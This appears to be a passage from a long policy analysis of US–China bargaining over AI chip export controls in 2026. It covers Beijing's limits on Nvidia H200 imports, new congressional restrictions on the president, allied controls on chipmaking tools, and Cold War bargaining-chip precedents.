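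Rented computing is the largest unknown. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, but they do not publish how much of it Chinese customers use. If Chinese customers used 5 per cent, that would be 800,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Huawei will make in 2026. Smaller operators such as Megaspeed also rent to Chinese companies. The remote-access rule of November 2026 will reduce this supply, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that Nvidia had already asked its data-centre partners to earn at least 51 per cent of their cloud revenue from customers outside China.

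### How Beijing treated the chips it was offered

In July 2025 Washington promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Within weeks Chinese officials were telling companies to avoid it, especially for government work, and asking them to explain why they had not bought a Chinese chip. The officials suspected hidden features such as tracking, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that Nvidia stopped production, which left some 700,000 chips idle. In September China's internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

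Security may not have been China's main reason for discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep it dependent on American technology. UDN reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and other senior officials found the remark insulting, and that regulators privately asked companies to stop buying while raising doubts about security in public.

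The H200 was a much better offer. Soon after Trump announced it in December 2025, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million, almost three times what Nvidia had in stock (ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*). Officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and considered making them buy Chinese accelerators too (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Beijing at first told customs officers to keep the chips out. In January it conditionally approved about 400,000 for the three companies, but one source said buyers found the licences too restrictive to place final orders (HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*). A source told Reuters that by May buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to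 10 China firms*, 2026).

The two governments also wanted the chips in different places. According to a Financial Times report summarised in ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки*, Beijing was encouraging companies to use their Nvidia chips abroad, while the American licences required them to use the chips in China. Hong Kong offered a partial solution, since American export rules treat it as part of China but it lies outside the mainland. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, most of each company's allowance had to stay off the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted.

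By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. CNA also cites a July report that officials would let companies buy a limited number, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, and wanted the companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

The reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $27,000 each, the price ServerNews gave, they would cost $16 billion. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October would amount to only about 90,000 chips, even if all of them were H200s. Nvidia may still own most of the stock, or the sources may have overstated it.

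### Low need or an accepted shortage

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as the Chinese "try to build out their own chip stack", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The low number of orders could mean that Chinese companies no longer need the chip, or that their government won't let them buy it.

Market shares don't show how much access to American chips is still worth to China. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times. The share could fall that far even if Chinese companies bought no more domestic servers than before. If they bought 66 domestic and 34 foreign servers in the first year, then 66 domestic and 17.5 foreign ones in the second, the foreign share would fall to 21 per cent and they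 would have bought 16.5 fewer servers. Huawei's output is growing, so China's total probably rose, but the share doesn't show by how much.

Research firms also measure the market differently. IDC, which counts chips, found that Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the market in 2025. That leaves foreign suppliers with 59 per cent, well above TrendForce's figure of 34 per cent. A count of chips treats an H20 as equal to an H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance. And a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses American computing power without adding to sales in China.

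Prices are a better guide to need. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Some of the increase reflects a worldwide memory shortage, but buyers who could manage without Nvidia would not pay such prices.

They have also rushed to order weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion, which Nvidia can sell them under the current rules (The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*). Orders from all of China exceeded 6 million cards. These numbers probably exaggerate demand, because Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested, and customers who expect rationing tend to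 ask for more than they want. Still, the card performs much like the RTX Pro 6000D, which the regulator told them to stop buying in 2025.

Chinese developers say openly that they are short of computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called this its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, and Feith cites similar statements by leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. UDN reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese chips were just two years behind and that the only problem was that China could not make enough of them. He expected the shortage to last from 2026 to 2028 and to ease substantially in about five years. Although DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, it did most of the training on Nvidia's, according to the Financial Times' sources.

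The companies' need for American chips is therefore high, but the government is choosing to leave much of it unmet. Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large users of AI chips that anyone who refused to adopt domestic ones was a traitor. Beijing allows some H200 imports for training, where Huawei is weakest, but reserves the running of finished models for domestic suppliers. The policy clearly hurts these companies, but it gives Huawei reliable customers. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

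Importing H200s would take few sales from Huawei today, because Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has. Beijing is more likely worried about later years, when Huawei will need customers whose software already runs on its chips.

McGuire had another explanation for China's refusal of the H20, which he thought was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington did offer a better chip, the H200, a few months later, so the tactic may have worked. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too. It could be holding out for Blackwell, but if it only wanted a better offer, it would have had little reason to keep out most of the H200s while Chinese companies were paying triple for them.

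This matters for a bargain because Washington would be negotiating with the government, not with ByteDance. Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have also pressed Beijing to allow imports of the H200, so letting the chip in has become a favour China can do for the United States.

### What a year of licensed sales would add

Without licensed imports, China would get roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year, not counting rented chips. Huawei should produce about 880,000 in 2026, and Epoch puts its share of domestic output at about 80 per cent, which implies about 1.1 million from all Chinese companies together. Smuggling adds roughly 200,000 a year, if Epoch's middle estimate is spread over the three years or so to the end of 2025. The table compares this annual supply, and the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks China already has, with several possible quantities of H200s.

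| H200s that enter China in a year | Added to the year's supply | Added to existing computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (ten companies with 10,000 each) | 8% | 4% |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported cap) | 15% | 7% |
| 600,000 (the stock in Hong Kong) | 46% | 21% |
| 879,000 (American approvals from December to May) | 68% | 31% |
| 2 million (a high estimate of what the January rule allows) | 154% | 71% |

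The approvals may include chips other than the H200. The estimate also ignores differences in software, which would make the H200s more useful than their TPP implies, and it assumes that licensed chips would not replace chips from other sources. Huawei would probably still sell all it could make, but some buyers would switch from smuggled chips to licensed ones. If every licensed chip replaced a smuggled one, a 200,000-chip programme would add nothing to China's total, though it would make the chips cheaper and legal.

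The United States has approved enough chips to increase China's supply for the year by two thirds, but Beijing has admitted only enough to increase it by perhaps a tenth. An American offer to license more H200s would gain Washington very little in a negotiation, because it would not change how many chips Beijing admits.

### Which concessions keep their value

It will be several years before Chinese production makes a large shipment of H200s unimportant. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal 68 per cent of Huawei's expected output in 2026. They would still equal about 60 per cent in 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, because losing its stockpile of foreign HBM would cancel out most of its growth in output. By 2030 they might equal only 3 to 5 per cent, if Huawei's output reached the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario.

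For a company trying to train a leading model, the same chips lose value much sooner. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If that continued, a leading run in 2028 would need about 18 times as much as one in 2026, and 600,000 H200s would supply the same share of it as 34,000 would today. Huawei also plans to have a chip that outperforms the H200 by the end of 2027.

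Blackwell chips should hold their value longer. Epoch doesn't expect Huawei to have a chip close to the B200 until late 2028. Servers with Blackwell chips already sell illegally in China for more than 20 million yuan, over three times the price of an H200 server. But if Trump waits two or three years to allow Blackwell sales, as he has suggested, Huawei could have a rival chip by then, though probably not in large numbers.

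HBM could be worth more to China than either, because it would let Huawei finish more of its own chips. In one Epoch scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers can provide, and its output that year rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and a worldwide shortage would also limit legal sales, but even a quarter of that increase would exceed the 2 million H200s in the table. Beijing might also object less to foreign memory than to foreign processors, since Chinese laboratories would still be adapting their software to Huawei's chips.

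Lithography machines would bring China the most lasting gain. SMIC would need years to install them and learn to use them, but they would then let it make denser chips for many years, and China is unlikely to replace them with its own machines soon. That lasting gain also makes them the concession Washington would most regret if the deal failed. Allowing HBM sales would be somewhat safer because Washington could stop deliveries, although Huawei would keep the chips it had already built.

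Beijing restricts Nvidia chips at home to protect its own industry, but it has encouraged companies to use them abroad. A Chinese laboratory that rents Blackwell chips in Singapore takes little away from Huawei's sales on the mainland, and the operator can replace the chips as newer ones appear. Beijing may dislike depending on a service that Washington can cut off, but it seems to accept that risk more readily than large imports of H200s. Its Commerce Ministry's threat of countermeasures in November suggests that it values remote access highly. This access has also just become more valuable in negotiations, because Washington can now offer to relax the November rule.

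### Whether Washington has to hurry

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe gave the best reason for making an offer early. He warned that China would have less to lose by staying out of an agreement once it could make good chips itself. Huang has made a commercial version of the argument. He said in 2025 that Washington had assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this was now "clearly wrong", according to HotHardware. Huang wanted to sell chips rather than trade them for safety commitments, but if he is right, China will concede less for them as time passes. Kyle Chan of Brookings and the consultant Paul Triolo also see growing confidence in Beijing, though neither concludes that the United States should therefore offer a bargain.

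McGuire expects China's chip shortage to get worse, because demand for computing power is growing much faster than Chinese production, and he sees no reason for the US to give up its advantage. By his reasoning, American negotiators would be in a stronger position if they waited until 2028. Epoch's figures largely support him on the hardware. Nvidia's best chips already have nearly seven times the processing power of Huawei's, and Epoch expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

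However, a widening hardware gap may not make Beijing concede more to close it. Chinese officials refused most of the H200s during a severe shortage, and they may refuse chips again in 2028 if the deal requires letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. By then, Chinese companies will also have spent two more years adapting their models to Huawei's chips, so they could make better use of the Huawei chips they have.

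The case for hurrying a deal is therefore weak for HBM and chipmaking tools, which China will probably still need in 2030. It is stronger for Blackwell chips, because after about 2028 a deal would offer China little that Huawei could not. It is probably too late for a deal on the H200, because Washington has already licensed more of these chips than Beijing will let in.

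## Whether a US president can deliver a relaxation

Access to HBM, Blackwell chips or rented computing is valuable to Beijing only if Washington can provide it and sustain it. A US president can relax most of the chip controls without Congress's approval. By early December 2026, however, Congress was close to limiting that power, and some of what China wants most comes from countries with their own export controls.

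### What the president can do alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law behind the chip controls. It lets the president restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and it has the Commerce Department write the rules and decide on licences. The Act largely lets the executive choose which chips to control. A president who wants to loosen a control can therefore have the department change the rule, or just approve more licence applications, without a vote in Congress.

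The H200 sales required very few decisions. BIS changed its review policy once, then approved just 21 licence applications, which covered all the chips it had cleared by May, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The president or his successor can withdraw such permissions just as easily. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence, and a new rule could restore the presumption of denial. A licence also doesn't require its holder to sell. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November even though it still had approvals, so a president who promised China chips would need the company's cooperation. Trump could probably get it, since he just persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive.

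The payments that Trump attached to chip sales are legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. The 15 per cent of China revenue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay closely resembled both. The administration could argue that the companies agreed voluntarily, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company was prepared to pay. The later 25 per cent tariff on H200s is legally safer because it is formally a tax on imports, though a court might still decide that a duty on goods passing through on their way to China is really an export tax.

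These legal doubts matter less to Beijing than they might seem to. The companies with the best grounds to sue want the sales, and a court could strike down the payment without cancelling the licences, though the administration would then have one less reason to grant them.

### The bills that Congress attached to the defence bill

Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to limit the president's discretion, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed a version of the act every year for half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law.

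The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required exporters to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the act from the 2025 defence bill. After the campaign succeeded, BIS put a similar condition into its January 2026 rule, but it can drop that condition at any time.

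As the GAIN AI Act was failing, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For at least 30 months, it would have made the government refuse licences for any chip better than those already allowed. It would also have required the government to give Congress a month's notice before changing the export rules. Four days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200.

Supporters of tighter controls did much better in 2026. The Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House version, which passed in July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), had no comparable chip restrictions. The Senate failed to open debate on its own bill that month, when a 50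 to 46 vote fell short of the 60 needed. That vote had little to do with chips, as Senate Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding.

Leaders of both chambers then agreed to put all three measures in the final bill. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval they needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that he had not publicly supported the measures before. By 4 December negotiators had not released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

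The AI OVERWATCH Act is Banks's successor to GAIN AI, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren is a cosponsor. Under the House version, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence in that time by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The version going into the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It is uncertain whether the 30-day review will remain alongside the ban.

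If Trump signed the ban in December 2026, its minimum term would end in June 2028. In Shenzhen he spoke of allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, so the ban might expire before he wanted to allow them. It would still stop him from offering earlier sales in a bargain, when Blackwell chips would be worth most to China.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, by location or through inventory checks. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. An industry group that includes Nvidia called such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use its own tracking software.

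Tracking would make it easier to sell chips to China with conditions attached, since American officials could check that the chips had stayed with the approved buyer. But Chinese officials cited suspected tracking features as a reason to avoid the H20. A law requiring such features would give them the same reason to refuse every later chip.

The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials first negotiate with key allies about stricter limits on sales to China, and would then require the administration to impose controls on foreign companies' exports. An earlier draft would have stopped ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened this, so the companies would need American permission instead. The softer version is better for a bargain because a president can grant permission in return for something, but can't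 waive a ban unless the law lets him.

The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but isn't one of the three measures. It would let the Commerce Department license the rental of computing power, which would settle much of the dispute over BIS's authority for the November rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own remote-access provisions, which the White House helped write, so the separate bill may matter less.

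### What a president could still offer

The table takes the concessions that might interest Beijing and compares the president's freedom to make them before and after the three measures.

| Possible offer | What the president needs now | If the three measures become law |
|---|---|---|
| More H200s | Licences from BIS | Licences for chips with tracking, perhaps after notice to Congress |
| Blackwell chips | A change of licensing policy | A new law, for at least 18 months |
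| Large rentals of computing | Licences under the November rule | Depends on the final remote-access provisions |
| Maintenance of chipmaking tools | A licence, and often an ally's consent | American permission for foreign firms too, and often an ally's consent |
| HBM | A licence and a willing foreign supplier | No reported change |
| No new controls for a fixed period | A decision not to issue any | Congress has just added some |

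The last row is a problem for anyone who wants a modest first bargain, because a president can promise only that his own administration will add no new controls. If Trump had made that promise in Shenzhen, Congress would have been preparing to break it within two weeks.

Congressional review of each licence would limit the president much less than a ban. He can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. If everyone voted, he could save a sale with the support of 34 senators or 146 members of the House. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. To lift a ban, he would need a majority of the House and in practice 60 senators.

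Still, a review would change what a negotiator could sensibly offer. Opponents would have a month's notice of a sale, which would give them time to organise. The negotiator would want safety commitments that a sceptical senator could understand and defend, such as published test results, rather than a general promise of cooperation.

A review would also complicate sales in instalments. If each of the four lots in the hypothetical deal for 100,000 H200s needed its own licence, Congress would get four chances to stop the deal, some of them after China had begun to admit inspectors, so Beijing might insist on one licence for all the chips. The administration could still hold back later shipments, but it would have to persuade Congress to accept the whole sale before China had done anything.

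### The Nvidia affair and the new majority

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will have their widest majorities in decades from 3 January, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, said he strongly supported the Senate's chip provisions. Senate Democrats had also pressured Trump over export controls during Xi's visit in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

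The scandal at Nvidia then brought many Republicans to the same view. Huang resigned after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials have accused her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

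What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed matters more for chip policy. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang learned of government investigations into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not sell to. Five months later Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified that he could not recall when he had learned of Teter's decision, and that his statements had been truthful.

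Few lawmakers seemed satisfied. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after a closed session with Teter that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game company. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused the company of "a pattern of disregard for national security" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them.

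Trump's part in Huang's return made the quarrel worse. After the board reinstated Huang, Trump told CNBC, "I made the deal." Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I made the deal'* also reports that Trump at first denied discussing Huang with Xi in Shenzhen, but later said they had talked about him "at length". Trump was worried that China might recruit Huang to run Huawei. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, responded to the reinstatement by promising strong export controls.

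Huang has been the most influential advocate of selling chips to China, and he returned to his job with much less credibility in Congress. Any relaxation that Trump proposes soon will look to many members like a favour to Nvidia, even if China makes real safety commitments in return. A negotiator therefore has good reason to begin with something that earns Nvidia nothing, such as permission to service chipmaking tools.

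A former congressman argues against the three new bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), saying they would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. His side was losing in early December, when both parties' leaders in both chambers supported the measures.

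### Treasury against Commerce

Divisions within the administration also affect whether the president's decisions take effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for tighter limits, with support from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted them.

According to six unnamed sources in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, in August and on 5 November, but Lutnick and his under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, delayed it each time. At the 5 November meeting, Lutnick warned that the new controls would "start a trade war with China". Trump overruled him. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back", but nothing had happened by 11 November, when the article appeared. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not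 immediately comment on the rest. The sources clearly wanted to blame Lutnick, so their account may exaggerate his role.

Bessent got the remote-access rule on 16 November, hours before he and Trump left for Asia. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) calls it a defeat for Lutnick. When reporters asked Trump about the split that day, he described one view as not wanting to "insult China" and the other as doing "what you have to do", and would not say that either was wrong. A week later, more than six months after Trump's first reported approval, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

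If officials could delay tighter controls for half a year, they could probably delay looser ones too. If Trump promised Xi a sale, it would still have to go through BIS, and departments that opposed it could ask for more reviews, attach conditions, or alert Congress in advance. China could not easily tell such obstruction from bad faith.

The split is not simply between friends and opponents of China. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, also thinks the controls are now sufficient, and told CNBC on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Shortly before the rule came out, when Congress was already backing more curbs, he had said of the existing ones, "We just need them enforced" (the headline quotation in Stanciuc 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). Congress therefore wants to go further than the administration's leading advocate of tighter controls.

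Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, read the new rule as a signal that Bessent would not let cooperation on AI risk get in the way of chip limits. A Treasury secretary with that reputation would be better placed than Lutnick to defend a bargain in Congress, because members could not easily accuse him of serving Nvidia's interests.

### What other countries control

Washington has the most control over finished AI chips, which American companies design. Its control over the machines and memory that would help China make its own chips depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

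ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In early 2023 the Biden administration persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to add export controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. Both governments wrote these rules into their own law. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted countries that had comparable controls.

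South Korea matters because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American rules cover their exports to China because their factories use American technology. Taiwan is home to the foundry TSMC, and in 2025 its government added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies to which exports require a licence.

A US president therefore could not give China an ASML machine. He could drop the American objection, but the Dutch government would still have to approve the export, and it might refuse. An American licence for TSMC to make Huawei's chips would not remove Taiwan's own licence requirement, and its government has strong reasons not to help a Chinese company with military ties. HBM is easier, because the American rule is the main legal obstacle. But SK Hynix and Samsung would also have to be willing to sell to China during a worldwide shortage, when Nvidia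 will buy nearly everything they make.

Washington also cannot keep chipmaking machines from China by itself for long. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so every new restriction costs the Dutch money. If The Hague relaxed its rules, China could obtain machines that the United States wanted to keep as bargaining chips. American law gives Washington some power to prevent this, because the machines contain American parts or technology, and the MATCH Act would require the administration to use that power if negotiations failed.

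The pressure could weaken the American position over time. In its 1998 defence bill, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. According to Townhall, foreign manufacturers then developed satellites with no American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. Toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron and ASML would find it much harder to remove American parts, because their machines are more complex and some of the parts have no good substitute, but they would have a stronger reason to try.

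The MATCH Act may also damage the talks more than the ban on Blackwell chips does. The consultant Paul Triolo expects Beijing to see the act as an attack on China's right to develop, which Xi has called a red line, and to retaliate strongly against all three measures. Chinese factories use ASML's machines every day, whereas Beijing has itself kept most American chips out, so it can hardly claim that a ban on Blackwell sales takes away something it was using.

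### How much Beijing should discount a promise

A relaxation that might not last is worth less to China. Suppose Beijing values access to some American chips at 10 points a year for four years, or 40 points in all. If it is sure of the first year but sees a one-in-four chance of losing access permanently in each later year, the expected values for the four years are 10, 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2 points. The total is about 27, so China should offer about a third less than it would for guaranteed access.

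Beijing can reduce this loss by asking for most of the chips early. It can also favour concessions that keep their value after US policy changes, such as lithography machines rather than rented computing. Political uncertainty in Washington therefore pushes China towards the concessions that are hardest for the United States to reverse.

Beijing has good reason to discount a president's promise to relax chip controls, so far mainly because the executive branch has reversed itself on the H20 and on its remote-access rule. Congress undid part of a trade bargain with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but it has not yet overturned any of Trump's chip concessions. In 2025 it threatened to act and then gave way. The new defence bill would be the first to overturn one, though it would still leave H200 licences in place.

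China has kept making agreements with Washington despite these reversals, but the successful ones have been short or easy to abandon. The exchange of chip software for rare earths took only weeks, and the Busan truce expires a week after the new Congress takes office. Governments that have little trust in each other's promises would behave this way, although they might also choose short terms to keep up the pressure. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks Beijing is unlikely to rely entirely on Trump's goodwill and the next president, and expects it to replace American chips faster.

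### Whether tied hands help the negotiator

Congress could also strengthen an American negotiator's position. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who can't make a concession may do better than one who can, because the other side has to meet his terms or go without a deal. An American official could tell his Chinese counterpart that he would personally accept a promise to share test results, but the Senate would block the chip sale unless inspectors could check the results.

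Suppose the president would license some chips in return for safety commitments worth at least 4 points to the United States, and China would give commitments worth up to 10. If they split the difference, they agree on 7. If Congress would block any deal worth less than 8, they have to settle between 8 and 10, and the midpoint is 9, which is 2 points better for the United States. But if China would give no more than 6, the president could get 5 without Congress, whereas Congress would block any deal China would accept, leaving the United States with nothing.

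China's commitments on AI so far have been undemanding, which suggests that the limit of what it will concede may be low. If so, Congress is more likely to prevent a bargain than to improve one. Supporters of a role for Congress could reasonably answer that a bargain worth only 5 points was not worth the chips, particularly if they think the president sets his minimum too low.

The Trump administration has made little use of this advantage. In December 2025, just after the SAFE Chips Act was introduced in the Senate, Trump could have told Xi that only a substantial Chinese concession would keep Congress from blocking H200 sales. The White House instead backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, and Trump announced the sales without a public concession from China. In 2026 his officials helped draft parts of the new bills but did not endorse them. They told Beijing that the controls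 were not negotiable, so China has no terms it could meet to have them relaxed.

The threat from Congress may still have helped in a less deliberate way, by giving Xi a reason to stay close to Trump as his best protection against new controls. This advantage will shrink once the bills pass, because Trump will have failed to block them. He could not easily veto the defence bill, because it includes a pay rise for service members and Congress overrode his veto of the one for 2021.

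Trump will probably meet Xi in Miami on 14 December with the three measures newly passed or about to pass. He could not promise to undo them, but he could offer to enforce them leniently, for instance by readily allowing maintenance on tools that Chinese factories already own. Beijing would then rely on his discretion again, and a hostile Congress would be watching how he used it.

Limits on the president's authority could produce safety commitments only if Congress let him relax a control once China met certain conditions. For example, Congress could ban Blackwell sales unless he certified that Chinese developers had accepted specified tests. The American negotiator would then have a minimum demand that he couldn't lower, and China would know that Congress had agreed to the exchange in advance. None of the bills, as their sponsors describe them, contains such a condition. According to the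 transcript Hendrix published, Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" and the key "must be thrown away".

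## What Cold War bargaining-chip weapons show

During the Cold War, American presidents often asked Congress to pay for a new weapon by arguing both that the country needed it and that the Soviet Union might limit its own forces if the United States gave up the weapon. Anyone who wants to trade chip controls for safety commitments has to make similar claims about the controls. What happened to those weapons therefore helps show whether a government can trade away something it has called essential.

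By 1977 the practice was familiar enough to be the subject of a scholarly article, *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977). SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was the main Soviet-American arms negotiation of the 1970s. Under President Ronald Reagan, the broader idea of arming first to get better terms became official policy. *Negotiating from strength* (Einhorn, 1985) is a short book about that idea.

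At first sight, Cold War bargaining-chip weapons have a poor record. In *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, a participant in the negotiations recalled that supporters of almost every strategic weapon proposed in the SALT years had called it a bargaining chip at some point. The United States then deployed all of these weapons in large numbers, except its missile defence.

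### Safeguard and the treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming missiles. In *What Went Wrong With Arms Control?* (1985, reprinted in Foreign Affairs' *A New Cold War?*, 2018), Thomas Schelling explained why strategists feared such systems. A defence that failed against a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike, so it would reward whoever struck first. It would also give each side a reason to build more missiles to get through the other's defences.

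In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up missile defences and freeze their nuclear forces. Moscow refused. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) explains that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence and catching up in offensive missiles, where it presumably did not want a freeze to keep it behind.

The United States first planned a missile defence to protect the whole country from Soviet missiles, then one to protect cities from Chinese missiles. Under President Richard Nixon the plan became Safeguard, a defence of missile and bomber bases. According to *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020), the Senate came within one vote of ending the programme in August 1969. A year later the administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Some members of Congress replied that money for research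 would give the negotiators enough leverage, but they lost to those who thought Washington would have nothing to trade unless it was committed to deploying the system.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers each, and a protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States ran its site in North Dakota only briefly before deciding it was not worth the cost.

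Nixon gave up less in the SALT agreements than it seemed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) concedes that the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances" and that even a version with four sites tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. The notes also describe as a success that the agreements interrupted Soviet programmes and left alone the American ones the administration wanted.

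Soviet leaders could follow the Senate's votes, and Woolf thinks they may have discounted Safeguard for that reason. They may also have doubted the cost and feasibility of missile defence, in which case they might have accepted limits even if the United States had built nothing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon's negotiators had mixed motives too, pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage at once. When both sides have several reasons to sign a treaty, it is hard to credit any one bargaining chip with the result.

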